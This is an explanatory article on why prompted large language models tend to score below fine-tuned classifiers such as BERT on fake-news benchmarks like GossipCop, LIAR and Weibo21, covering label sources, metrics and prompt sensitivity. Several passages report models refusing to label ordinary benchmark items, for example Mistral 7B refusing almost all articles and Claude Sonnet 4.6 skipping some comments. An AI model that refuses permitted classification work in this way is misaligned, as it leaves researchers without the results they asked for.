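# Why prompted large language models underperform trained classifiers at detecting fake news

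## The task and the two kinds of detector

Fake news detection is the task of automatically deciding whether a news item, post or claim is false or misleading. A system reads the item and labels it, usually as "real" or "fake". Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labelled items, and score each system by how well its labels match the existing ones.

Studies of fake news detection often compare two kinds of system. A trained classifier is a model, usually a small one, whose weights (the numbers that determine its output) researchers have adjusted using thousands of labelled items from the benchmark. A prompted model is a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that receives written instructions and perhaps a few examples but no training on the task. On many benchmarks the trained classifier scores higher, although the prompted model is far larger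 and has learned from far more text. This result is easier to understand when we consider where the labels came from and what information each system had.

### What counts as fake

Fake news has no agreed definition. *Fake News Detection on Social Media* (Shu, Sliva and colleagues, 2017) defines it narrowly as a news article that is "intentionally and verifiably false". This leaves out honest mistakes, satire that readers can recognise as satire, and conspiracy theories that nobody can confirm or refute. The paper treats detection as a function that returns 1 for a fake article and 0 for anything else. *A Survey of Fake News* (2018) gives both a broad definition, any false news, and a narrow one that requires intent and a news outlet as publisher. In practice, benchmarks tend to leave out intent because they mostly borrow their labels from fact-checkers, who can establish that a story is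 false much more easily than why someone wrote it.

Fact-checking is a related task. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides it into three stages: finding a claim worth checking, retrieving evidence, and reaching a verdict from that evidence. The survey's example is Donald Trump's statement in a 2020 debate that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website, found a gain of about 450,000 before the pandemic and rated the claim false. The error isn't evident from the statement alone, so someone had to look up the figure. In most benchmarks, fake news detection doesn't include retrieving evidence. The system is given the text of the item and has to judge it from the wording, its plausibility and any knowledge retained from training.

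The two tasks overlap. Some benchmarks for fake news detection consist of single claims that professional fact-checkers investigated, and researchers give a system the claim without the investigation. Guo and colleagues cite several early studies of this kind, and warn that a system relying on surface patterns will miss well-presented misinformation.

### Where the labels come from

*Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) introduced LIAR, a set of 12,836 short political statements, mostly from 2007 to 2016. The statements come from speeches, interviews, advertisements and social media posts, and each has a PolitiFact rating. According to *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013), a staff writer researches the claim and recommends a rating, then a panel of at least three editors decides based on the information available when the speaker made the statement.

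The scale has six ratings. "True" means accurate with nothing important missing, and "mostly true" means accurate but in need of clarification. A "half true" statement is partly accurate but omits important details or context. A "mostly false" statement contains some truth but leaves out facts that would change the impression it gives. (LIAR uses PolitiFact's earlier name for this rating, "barely true".) "False" means inaccurate, and "pants on fire" means inaccurate and ridiculous. Much of the scale therefore depends on what a statement leaves out.

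Wang also included data from PolitiFact's Flip-O-Meter, which rates whether a politician has changed position. A "full flop" became "false" and a "half flip" became "half true", so some of LIAR's "false" labels mark a change of position. To check the labels, Wang reread a random sample of PolitiFact's reports and agreed with the verdicts at a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. (Kappa measures agreement after discounting chance; 1 is perfect.) This is a weaker check than researching the claims again, because it tests only whether a second reader finds the reports convincing.

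Most detection studies use two labels, so researchers split the scale in two, which *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023) calls the common approach. The detection system in *TELLER* (2024) counts "true" and "mostly true" as true, and "barely true", "false" and "pants on fire" as false. "Half true" doesn't clearly belong in either group.

*FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018) is easy to confuse with LIAR because it also uses PolitiFact's verdicts. It collects whole news articles that PolitiFact had judged, 432 fake and 624 real. When the original page was gone, Shu and colleagues looked for an archived copy or took the closest match from a web search.

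The other part of FakeNewsNet covers celebrity gossip and is much larger. GossipCop, a website that checked entertainment stories, scored each one from 0 (fake) to 10 (real), and Shu and colleagues labelled every story with a score under 5 as fake. Since the site's headlines tend to deny the rumour (for example, "NOT wearing" an engagement ring), they removed the negative words and searched for the original story. Almost 90% of GossipCop's stories scored under 5, because the site existed to expose false ones. To get more real items, the team added articles from E! Online, an entertainment outlet they considered trustworthy, and counted them all as real. The resulting dataset has 5,323 fake items and 16,817 real ones. The two classes come largely from different publishers, so a classifier can learn differences between publishers as well as differences between true and false stories.

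Weibo21 is the standard Chinese counterpart. Nan, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *MDFEND*, built it from posts on the social network Sina Weibo between December 2014 and March 2021. A post counts as fake if Weibo's Community Management Center officially judged it misinformation. The real posts had been verified by NewsVerify, a platform that finds and checks suspicious items on Weibo, so both classes were checked. After duplicates were removed, the dataset had 4,488 fake posts and 4,640 real ones.

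Each of the four datasets uses a different procedure to label items "fake". This variety is normal. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) gathered 75 datasets in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* and found that each study applied its own criteria for sorting true from false.

### How a trained classifier reaches a label

A fake-news detector might have to judge an item like this invented one, in the style of GossipCop: "Mara Voss secretly married her drummer in Lisbon, insider says." In many comparisons, the trained classifier is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in *BERT* (2018). BERT is an encoder, meaning it turns text into numbers for another component to use. It learns a good deal about English before it is trained on any news. The team hid 15% of the words and word pieces in a large collection of books and Wikipedia articles and trained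 the model to guess what was missing. The smaller of their two versions has 110 million weights.

A program first splits the item into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. A common word like "married" is likely to be one token, while a rare surname is split into several. The program also puts a special marker, which stands for no word, in front of the text. BERT represents every token as a vector, a list of 768 numbers, and passes the vectors through twelve layers. In each layer, every vector takes in information from the tokens on both sides of it. By the end, the vector for "married" depends on "secretly" and "insider says", and the vector for the marker serves as a summary of the whole item.

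To this the researchers add one new part, an output layer. It is a grid of 2 × 768 weights, with one row for each label. Multiplying the summary vector by the grid gives a score *s* for each label, and a function called softmax turns the two scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(fake) = e^s(fake) / (e^s(fake) + e^s(real))

If the scores are 1.2 for fake and 0.2 for real, the probability of fake is about 0.73.

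The scores are meaningless at first because the new weights are random. During training, the program computes a loss for each labelled item, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. For the Voss story, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the benchmark labels it as fake, and −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, if the benchmark labels it as real. The program then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, in BERT's own layers as well as the new one, and repeats this process, called fine-tuning, with the next batch. For one set of language tests, Devlin and colleagues went through the training items three times in batches of 32. They reported that each of their results took at most an hour on a single specialised Google processor.

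Studies train BERT differently. Nan and colleagues froze BERT's weights in their Weibo21 baseline and trained only the layers on top. In *Bad Actor, Good Advisor*, Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT separately on 3,884 items from GossipCop and 5,204 from Weibo21. They truncated texts at 170 tokens and kept the version of each model that did best on a separate validation set. Many of the same comparisons also include RoBERTa, an encoder derived from BERT and similar in size.

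The classifier has to infer the labellers' rule from patterns across thousands of labelled examples, without a definition of fake news. It can also learn accidental patterns that correlate with the labels.

### How a prompted model reaches a label

GPT and Llama models are decoders. They read from left to right and predict the next token over and over, which is how they produce text. To get a verdict out of one, a researcher writes a prompt. Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, put theirs together from an instruction that explains the task and the labels, the item itself, and a restriction on the form of the answer. With no labelled examples this is zero-shot prompting:

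> Decide whether this news item is real or fake. Answer with one word.
> Item: Mara Voss secretly married her drummer in Lisbon, insider says.

Pelrine and colleagues used different prompts to have GPT-4 rate a statement's truthfulness. One asked for a score from 0 to 100, which they split at 50 in the simplest version. A second asked for 0 or 1, and a third also allowed 0.5 where the model was uncertain or the statement lacked context.

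Few-shot prompting puts a handful of labelled items in front of the one in question:

> Decide whether the last news item is real or fake. Answer with one word.
> Item: Ines Calder's new album comes out on 4 May. Label: real.
> Item: Friends fear Tom Arrow has only weeks to live. Label: fake.
> Item: Mara Voss secretly married her drummer in Lisbon, insider says. Label:

The examples in the prompt don't change the model's weights. They are more text for it to condition on, and they have no effect once the prompt is gone. Hu and colleagues tried two, four and eight examples with GPT-3.5 and chose four, two of real news and two of fake.

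The step-by-step form, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting, asks for reasons before the verdict:

> Decide whether this news item is real or fake. Think step by step about the wording and about how likely the event is, then answer with one word.
> Item: Mara Voss secretly married her drummer in Lisbon, insider says.

With chain-of-thought prompting, a model might reason that a story's only source is an unnamed insider, that "secretly" is typical of gossip writing, and that the story is therefore fake. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used a few-shot form, with worked examples of reasoning in the prompt, and showed large gains on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. Those results don't show whether the method also helps with gossip stories. Hu and colleagues tested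 a zero-shot version, which only adds a sentence such as "Let's think step by step", and a few-shot version, for which they reused reasoning from the zero-shot run wherever it was sound and had led to the right label. Maggini and colleagues also tried a codebook, which gives explicit rules for assigning each label, with clear and borderline examples.

Unlike a trained classifier, a prompted model can also fail to give a label. When GPT-4 refused to rate a statement, Pelrine and colleagues assigned a label at random to keep their scores comparable with other work. Maggini and colleagues counted unreadable answers as wrong.

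### Accuracy, precision, recall and macro F1

Accuracy, the share of items a system labels correctly, is misleading when one class is much larger than the other. The GossipCop test set that Hu and colleagues used has 1,024 real items and 234 fake ones. A detector that labels every item "real" gets 1,024 of 1,258 right, an accuracy of 81%, but detects none of the fake ones.

Precision and recall are calculated for one class at a time. Precision for "fake" is the share of items the system labels fake that are fake, and recall is the share of fake items that it labels fake. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either is low. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, so the 234 fake items together count as much as the 1,024 real ones.

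The always-"real" detector makes no "fake" predictions, so its precision on that class is zero divided by zero. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) gives an equivalent formula for F1 that avoids this: twice the number of correct predictions for a class, divided by the number of predictions of that class plus the number of items in it. For "fake" this is 0 / (0 + 234) = 0. For "real" it is 2 × 1,024 / (1,258 + 1,024), or 0.90. The average is 0.45.

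Compare an invented detector that calls 234 items fake and is right about half of them:

| | Always answers "real" | Calls 234 items fake, 117 correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81% | 81% |
| F1 on fake items | 0 | 0.50 |
| F1 on real items | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Macro F1 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

The two kinds of detector have similar accuracy but different macro F1 scores, and most of the difference in macro F1 comes from the fake class. As a baseline, Opitz shows that random guessing has a macro F1 of at most 0.5 when there are two classes.

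Macro F1 still depends on the mix of classes. On the Weibo21 test set that Hu and colleagues used, which has 1,137 real items and 814 fake, the score of a detector that always answers "real" drops to 0.37, so equal scores on two datasets need not mean equal skill. Opitz also points out that the name macro F1 is used for a second formula, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. The two formulas can give scores that differ by as much as 0.5 on the same predictions.

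## How large the gap is, and where it disappears

The size of the gap depends mostly on the benchmark. Trained classifiers lead clearly on GossipCop and narrowly on Weibo21. On LIAR they finish about level with the best prompted models, and on one small benchmark of news articles they lose badly. The wording of the prompt and the version of the model also matter, sometimes by ten points or more. (A point here is 0.01 of an F1 score or one percentage point of accuracy.)

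### GPT-3.5 against BERT on Weibo21 and GossipCop

Hu and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. Before comparing it with BERT they removed duplicate items and split both datasets by time, so that BERT learned from older news and faced newer news in the test. Without these steps BERT could have met copies of the test items during training, and its score would have been too high. The design is therefore stricter on the trained classifier than a random split. The macro F1 scores were:

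| | Weibo21 | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0.676 | 0.568 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot, step by step | 0.677 | 0.666 |
| GPT-3.5, four examples | 0.725 | 0.697 |
| GPT-3.5, four examples, step by step | 0.681 | 0.702 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.753 | 0.765 |

BERT beats every GPT-3.5 prompt on both datasets. It leads the best prompt by 2.8 points on Weibo21 and 6.3 on GossipCop, and the plain zero-shot prompt by 7.7 and 19.7 points. Hu and colleagues report relative increases, which look larger (up to 34.6% on GossipCop). With no examples, GPT-3.5 did only a little better than random guessing on GossipCop's celebrity gossip.

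No prompting style was best on both datasets. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the zero-shot score by almost ten points on GossipCop but not at all on Weibo21, and when the prompt included four examples, it lowered the Weibo21 score by more than four points. The gaps of 2.8 and 6.3 points use GPT-3.5's best prompt for each dataset, so they could easily have been larger with a single prompt chosen in advance. The 2.8-point gap on Weibo21 is small, and with 1,951 test items, a score near 0.75 has a sampling error of about one point for each system.

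### A tie on LIAR

At about the same time, Pelrine and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a stronger model and a different benchmark. They gave GPT-4 LIAR's 1,267 test statements, with the six ratings reduced to two, and fine-tuned nine encoders on LIAR's training statements. GPT-4, answering 0 or 1 without any examples, reached an F1 of 0.665. The best encoder, a BERT variant called ConvBERT, reached 0.658, and the other eight fell between 0.610 and 0.645.

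This result is better read as a tie than as a win for GPT-4, because ConvBERT was slightly ahead on accuracy (66.7% against 66.5%) and the sampling error on a test of this size is more than one point. How the researchers asked made a bigger difference. When GPT-4 gave a score from 0 to 100 and they split the range at 50, its F1 fell to 0.609, below all nine encoders. Moving the split to the point that worked best on separate validation statements raised its F1 to 0.681.

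Systems with similar overall scores can also make different mistakes. Pelrine and colleagues compared GPT-4's 0-to-100 answers with those of RoBERTa-large, leaving out the statements GPT-4 had refused to rate. GPT-4 was right and RoBERTa wrong on 241 statements, while RoBERTa was right and GPT-4 wrong on 174. They disagreed on about a third of the test set. Two systems using the same information about each statement would probably agree far more often.

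### The same prompt, a later version

The size of the gap also depends on the version of GPT-4. The 66.5% accuracy came from the version that OpenAI released in March 2023. When Pelrine and colleagues repeated the test with the June 2023 version and the same prompt, accuracy fell to 56.0%. Measured with the later version, trained classifiers beat GPT-4 on LIAR by about ten points.

Three of the same researchers looked into this further with a new colleague. Vergho, Godbout and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing GPT-4 and Open-Source Language Models in Misinformation Mitigation*, added new runs to the earlier results, including runs with the zero-shot prompt from Hu and colleagues. That prompt also asks for one of two answers and is close to a paraphrase of Pelrine and colleagues' 0-or-1 prompt. Accuracy on LIAR, in percent, came out as follows:

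| Prompt | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4, June 2023 | GPT-3.5, March 2023 | GPT-3.5, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 100 | 64.9 | – | 67.3 | 62.2 |
| Answer 0 or 1 | 66.5 | 56.0 | 65.5 | 53.6 |
| Hu and colleagues' zero-shot prompt | 67.6 | 65.1 | 57.3 | 53.7 |

The June version of GPT-4 loses only 2.5 points with the paraphrase, so most of the ten-point fall comes from combining one wording with one version. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that GPT-4 had become much worse at judging political statements. GPT-3.5 is less stable, with accuracy on the same statements ranging from 53.6% to 67.3%. That range is more than twice the 6.3-point gap between its best prompt and BERT on GossipCop.

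Vergho and colleagues suggest that this instability might explain why Hu and colleagues found trained classifiers ahead and Pelrine and colleagues found the reverse. The evidence partly supports this. Hu and colleagues' wording was the worst of the three for the March version of GPT-3.5, lowering its score on LIAR by eight to ten points, and a similar loss on GossipCop would account for a good part of the zero-shot gap there. But the two studies also used different benchmarks, and the trained classifiers' scores varied at least as much between them as the prompted models' did. BERT scored 0.765 on GossipCop and 0.753 on Weibo21 but only 0.645 on LIAR. GPT-3.5's best results were 0.702 and 0.725 on the first two and 67.3% accuracy on LIAR, whose classes are nearly balanced. The measures differ slightly, but the gap closes on LIAR mainly because training helps less there.

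### Open, closed and small models

*Open, Closed, or Small Language Models for Text Classification?* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares three groups of models: the closed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two sizes of Meta's openly available Llama 2, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa. The prompted models rated each item's truthfulness from 0 to 100. They were tested with no examples and with two examples per class, and the table gives each model's better result.

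| | LIAR (accuracy, %) | CT-FAN-22 (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 50.0 | 0.212 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 49.1 | 0.254 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.5 | 0.437 |
| GPT-4 | 66.3 | 0.420 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 61.5 | 0.216 |

Llama 2 did no better than chance on LIAR, and the larger version did no better than the smaller. Vergho and colleagues later got 62.9% from Zephyr, an open model with only 7 billion weights, so size doesn't explain why some prompted models do well and others do badly. The GPT-4 in this table is the June 2023 version, which dropped to 56.0% with the 0-or-1 prompt but did fine with the 0-to-100 prompt.

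GPT-3.5 beat RoBERTa by seven points, but ConvBERT, the best encoder, had reached 66.7% on the same benchmark. Yu and colleagues report an error of about three points for GPT-3.5's score, so its lead over ConvBERT would be within the noise.

On CT-FAN-22, by contrast, the GPT models had about twice RoBERTa's macro F1. The dataset consists of full news articles that the organisers of a shared research competition gathered from 15 fact-checking websites, labelled with three grades of truthfulness and a vague fourth category, "other". The GPT models led even though Yu and colleagues counted every "other" article as an error for them, since no truthfulness score corresponds to that label. CT-FAN-22 has only 900 training articles, against 10,269 statements for LIAR. Yu and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's low score to the variety of the sources, noting that a RoBERTa trained on LIAR did slightly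 better on CT-FAN-22 (0.268) than one trained on CT-FAN-22 itself (0.230). Too little data would produce the same result, and their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Either way, a trained classifier needs enough examples that resemble the test items, and prompted models do better when it lacks them.

Yu and colleagues also tested models on tasks that don't involve judging truth. On a standard test of finding names in news text, RoBERTa scored 94.3 and GPT-3.5 scored 79.8. Trained classifiers commonly lead in text classification, so some of the causes of their lead on fake news benchmarks are probably not specific to fake news.

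One of these side experiments suggests where such a lead can come from. RoBERTa beat GPT-3.5, 82.3 to 75.4, at identifying which party a Canadian Twitter user supported from the user's tweets. The researchers picked 180 users on whom the two models had disagreed and asked a political scientist to read the tweets and name the party, which the political scientist couldn't do for 54 of them. The expert's answers agreed with GPT-3.5's at a kappa of 0.33 and with RoBERTa's at 0.07, which is close to chance. RoBERTa matched the labels better, yet made choices that a knowledgeable reader would not have made. Yu and colleagues conclude that it had picked up patterns in the training data other than the meaning of the tweets, such as which hashtag a group happened to use. The sample contains only disagreements, which are the relevant cases for explaining the gap, so the low kappa doesn't describe RoBERTa's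 answers in general.

### Small prompted models in 2025

*Detecting Fake News in the Era of Language Models* (Sabri, Hettiarachchi and Ranasinghe, 2025) compares trained and prompted models at sorting articles into real news, fake news written by people and fake news written by language models. The trained models, RoBERTa and BERT, learned from 3,703 articles, while the prompted models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, saw three, one of each kind. On 1,058 test articles, RoBERTa reached a macro F1 of 0.95, BERT 0.94, Llama 0.74 and Mistral 0.51.

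This is the widest gap in any of these studies, and probably the least informative about judging truth. Much of it comes from having to distinguish machine-written fakes from human ones. Mistral labeled 254 of the 327 machine-written articles "human fake," an error about who wrote them, not whether they are true. A support vector machine, an older method, reached 0.91 using only weighted word counts, so vocabulary alone is nearly enough for this task. The researchers also capped the fakes they generated themselves at 150 words, while the real articles averaged several hundred. Every trained system classified all of those generated fakes correctly except an even simpler word-count method, which got 98%. The two prompted models were also small for 2025. Sabri and colleagues suggest trying closed models and step-by-step prompting before drawing conclusions about prompted models in general.

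### Comparisons with models from 2025 and 2026

Few studies have set models from 2025 or 2026 beside a trained classifier on a standard fake news benchmark. The most direct is *MANTIS* (2026), from October 2026, whose main subject is a defence against rewritten news but whose baselines include three fine-tuned encoders and seven prompted models. The data are the political and celebrity parts of FakeNewsNet, with equal numbers of real and fake items and the most recent fifth of each class held back for testing. That leaves 1,584 test items for GossipCop and only 90 for PolitiFact. The macro F1 scores were:

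| | GossipCop | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.748 | 0.866 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.743 | 0.898 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.660 | 0.889 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion weights | 0.549 | 0.795 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 0.489 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 0.518 | 0.762 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.535 | 0.804 |

Among the prompted models in the table, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is from 2026, Qwen3 is from 2025, and the rest are from 2024. The table leaves out three small models from the same years, none of which does better than the best ones shown. On GossipCop, the best prompted model trails BERT by about 20 points, which is the gap Hu and colleagues measured between zero-shot GPT-3.5 and BERT. The match is partly coincidence because the test sets and prompts differ, but newer and larger models have not closed the gap on gossip. On PolitiFact articles the gap is nine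 points, but that is only about eight of the 90 test articles.

DeepSeek's reported accuracy on GossipCop is 60.2%, and its macro F1 is 0.535. With 792 items in each class, those figures are consistent only if the model got 779 right in one class and 175 in the other, which means it gave about 88% of all items the same label. BERT's accuracy and macro F1 are almost identical, so its errors fall fairly evenly on both classes. A model that favors one label this heavily may still rank fake items below real ones quite well but put the cutoff between them in the wrong place. Accuracy and F1 alone don't show whether that happened or the model simply can't judge gossip.

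*MANTIS* gave every prompted model one short instruction to act as a fact-checking journalist and answer in a single word, with no examples and no chance to reason. In Hu and colleagues' table, examples and reasoning added about 13 points on GossipCop. *MANTIS* also leaves out the leading commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It is good evidence that a 2026 model with a bare prompt still does worse than BERT on GossipCop, but it provides little evidence of how well prompting can work at its best.

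*A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5, given only the claim, beats most of six older trained systems, even though those systems also had news reports or fact-checking articles about the claim. The comparison uses two benchmarks of fact-checked claims, RAWFC, which has three labels, and LIAR-RAW, which has the six labels from LIAR. The team deliberately used a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 to show what their own method adds to a familiar model.

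The statement holds for precision and recall on RAWFC, but not for macro F1, where GPT-3.5 scores 0.444. That puts it ahead of one older system, level with another and behind four, the best of which scores 0.511. On LIAR-RAW it scores 0.251, ahead of three and behind three. These are still respectable results for a model that sees only the claim, though Wang and colleagues add that GPT-3.5 may have come across similar claims in its training data. We also can't tell from this comparison how a plain BERT fine-tuned on the claims alone would have done, because the older systems are elaborate designs that read evidence.

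Two studies of related tasks tested newer commercial models. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models sorted 900 Reddit comments about three false claims into those that spread the claim, those that corrected it and the rest. RoBERTa, trained on four fifths of the comments at a time, reached a macro F1 of 0.62. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.50 and the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 0.42, partly because it refused to label some comments. RoBERTa's training comments were about the same three claims as its test comments, an advantage it wouldn't have on a new rumour. *ProBel* (2026), which tested propaganda detection, reports scores of 0.657 for GPT-5 and 0.673 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on English text, against 0.735 for a model fine-tuned on the task. The fine-tuned model's lead is wider on Arabic text.

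Most recent work compares language models only with each other. *LiveFact* (2026) evaluates 18 of them, including GPT-5.2, and *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) evaluates 21 on posts about cancer, where GPT-5.5 and the much older GPT-4o are within half a point of each other without examples. On other material the generations differ enormously. In *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026), GPT-4o recognised about 10% of the fake articles that a language model had written from a direct request, and GPT-5.1 about 73%. (These are catch rates on fake items only, and a model that called everything fake would get 100%.)

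*MRAFnd* (2026), a comparison of zero-shot methods, reports that GPT-4o, reading only the text, has a macro F1 of 0.783 on the Chinese dataset Weibo21 and 0.650 on the English dataset GossipCop. Hu and colleagues' BERT scored 0.753 and 0.765, which would put GPT-4o three points ahead on Weibo21 and more than eleven behind on GossipCop. The Weibo21 result is the closest thing to a sign that the gap has closed there, but it is only suggestive because the two studies may not have used the same test items. The GossipCop result agrees with every other test on that dataset.

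### What counts as an explanation of the gap

Most of the things that make fake news detection hard affect any system that sees only the text, so they explain why scores are low in general but not why prompted large language models score lower than trained classifiers.

Let T be the trained classifier's score and P the prompted model's, so that the gap is T − P. Suppose researchers remove some difficulty, for example by adding missing context to each item, and the two scores rise by ΔT and ΔP. The new gap is

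(T + ΔT) − (P + ΔP) = (T − P) − (ΔP − ΔT).

The gap narrows only if ΔP, the change in the prompted model's score, is larger than ΔT, the change in the trained classifier's. A factor therefore explains the gap only if it lowers the prompted model's score more than the trained classifier's. A factor that lowers both scores equally explains why they are low, but not the gap.

Errors in the test labels show how easily this goes wrong. If a fraction e of the labels in a two-class test is wrong at random, a system whose true accuracy is a will appear to have an accuracy of

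a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a.

If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, true accuracies of 85% and 75% are measured as 78% and 70%. The gap shrinks from ten points to eight, so random labelling errors can't explain why prompted models trail. Consistent labelling quirks, however, would widen the gap. GossipCop, for example, counts every E! Online story as real. A classifier can learn that pattern from thousands of labelled items, but a model given only an instruction can't.

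A good explanation must also fit the pattern across benchmarks. Trained classifiers lead by a wide margin on GossipCop, have little or no lead on LIAR, and trail prompted models on CT-FAN-22. This rules out the simplest explanation, that trained classifiers win because they have seen more labelled examples. BERT led by as much as 20 points on GossipCop with 3,884 training items, while the encoders had no clear lead on LIAR with 10,269.

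## What labelled examples add: none, four or thousands

BERT and GPT-3.5 differ in size, design and pretraining as well as in whether they were trained on the benchmark, so comparing them can't show how much the labelled examples contribute. A cleaner test is to score one model twice, once with a prompt and once after fine-tuning.

### One model, prompted and then trained

Maggini and colleagues ran this test on ten datasets in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Bulgarian, in a study that appeared at a conference on web and social media in May 2026. Three datasets contain fake news. The other seven cover hyperpartisan (strongly one-sided) news, harmful tweets about COVID-19 and the political leaning of articles. The team fine-tuned seven encoders and four decoders with 7 to 12 billion weights, and also prompted three of the decoders: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral-Nemo and Qwen2.5 7B,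 all from 2024.

Adjusting every weight in a model that large is expensive, so the team used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of them. A grid of weights W becomes

W + (α / r) BA,

where B has only r columns and A only r rows. Maggini and colleagues set r to 8 and α to 16. For a grid of 4,096 × 4,096, which holds about 16.8 million weights, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The fine-tuned model is therefore still almost entirely the model that the team prompted.

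On FakeNewsNet the models saw only headlines, about 16 tokens long, and the fine-tuned versions learned from 18,556 of them. The scores are weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the two classes in proportion to their size:

| | No examples | Ten random examples | Best prompt of any kind | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.364 | 0.243 | 0.412 | 0.869 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.623 | 0.855 |
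| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.328 | 0.208 | 0.491 | 0.855 |
| RoBERTa-large | – | – | – | 0.893 |

Fine-tuning raised each model's score 23 to 46 points above what it achieved with its best prompt. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which its developer had not trained to follow instructions, got the highest score on this dataset, 0.945. The team never prompted that version, so how much it gained from fine-tuning is unknown.

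Across all ten datasets, Maggini and colleagues report that fine-tuning won in 28 of 33 cases. They don't explain how they reached 33 cases, but their tables allow a similar count. Comparing each of the three models' fine-tuned score with its best prompt's score on each dataset gives 25 wins in 30. This comparison favours prompting, because it picks the best of 17 to 19 prompts after the test scores are known. Three of the five exceptions come from the two smallest training sets, 645 hyperpartisan articles and 676 Spanish news articles.

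### Scores worse than guessing

The prompted scores on fake news are low enough to need checking. The best run on FakeNewsNet was Mistral-Nemo reasoning step by step, with a weighted F1 of 0.623 and an accuracy of 68.0%. About 74% of the headlines are true, so a detector that always answers "true" would score higher, with a weighted F1 of 0.63 and an accuracy of 74%. Without examples, Llama and Qwen got about a third of the headlines right, while random guessing would get about half.

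The Spanish and Portuguese results are stranger. Both test sets are half true and half fake, yet Mistral-Nemo got only 14.5% of the Spanish articles right without examples, and no prompt got more than 44% of the Portuguese ones right. Maggini and colleagues counted unreadable answers as wrong, which could push accuracy below 50%. They say such answers were few but don't give a rate for each language.

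When two classes are equally large and every item gets one of the two labels, the average F1 can't exceed the accuracy. Qwen's published Spanish scores without examples were an F1 of 0.469 and an accuracy of 33.5%, so many of its answers were probably neither label. If its errors were split evenly between the two classes, about 57% of its answers were neither label and 78% of the rest were correct. A single random example in the prompt raised its accuracy to 64.0%, with an F1 below that, which suggests that the example mainly corrected the form of the answers.

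Mistral-Nemo's F1 on Spanish news (0.144) is practically equal to its accuracy, so unreadable answers don't explain its score. It seems to have given readable answers that were wrong about 85% of the time. Random guessing would be right half the time, so a model that is wrong this often must be telling the two classes apart but swapping their labels. Reversing Mistral-Nemo's answers would give an accuracy of 85.5%, well above the 72.5% it reached after fine-tuning.

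Maggini and colleagues blame the small models' limited world knowledge, but a label reversed somewhere between the prompt and the scoring fits the numbers better. I would not use the Spanish and Portuguese results to judge how well prompting works in those languages, and the English results probably make training look more valuable than it is.

### The same gain in two other studies

Wang, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *MegaFake*, made the comparison tighter by using one short prompt throughout, which asks for a one-word verdict. Their dataset builds on FakeNewsNet. Two language models, GLM and Llama, restyled, altered, blended or invented stories to produce fake articles, and polished or summarised real stories to produce legitimate ones. The team fine-tuned three models on 32,000 items and tested them on 8,000. Accuracy on the version that GLM wrote was:

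| | Prompted, no examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B | 0.648 | 0.911 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.556 | 0.916 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 0.491 | 0.909 |
| DeBERTa | – | 0.909 |

Before training, the three large models were up to 16 points apart. Afterwards they were within a point of each other and level with DeBERTa, a small encoder. Using a larger model didn't have this effect, as the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5 scored 0.609 when prompted, below the 7-billion version. Mistral 7B scored 0.014 because it refused to judge almost all the articles.

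The "fake" and "legitimate" labels appear to have been swapped at some point in producing these prompted scores. The accuracy and the recall for each class together imply that about 74% of the test items in the GLM version and 77% in the Llama version are labelled "legitimate". Those are almost exactly the shares of fake articles among the machine-written ones (64,235 of 86,551 in the GLM version and 64,850 of 84,240 in the Llama version).

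Swapped labels make no difference to a fine-tuned model, which learns whichever label goes with each kind of article, but they may matter a great deal for a prompted one. If the team scored the prompted answers against swapped labels, Llama's true accuracy is about 42%, not the reported 56%, and GPT-4o's is about 56%, not 42%. Llama gains at least 36 points from fine-tuning either way, but the ranking of the prompted models could change.

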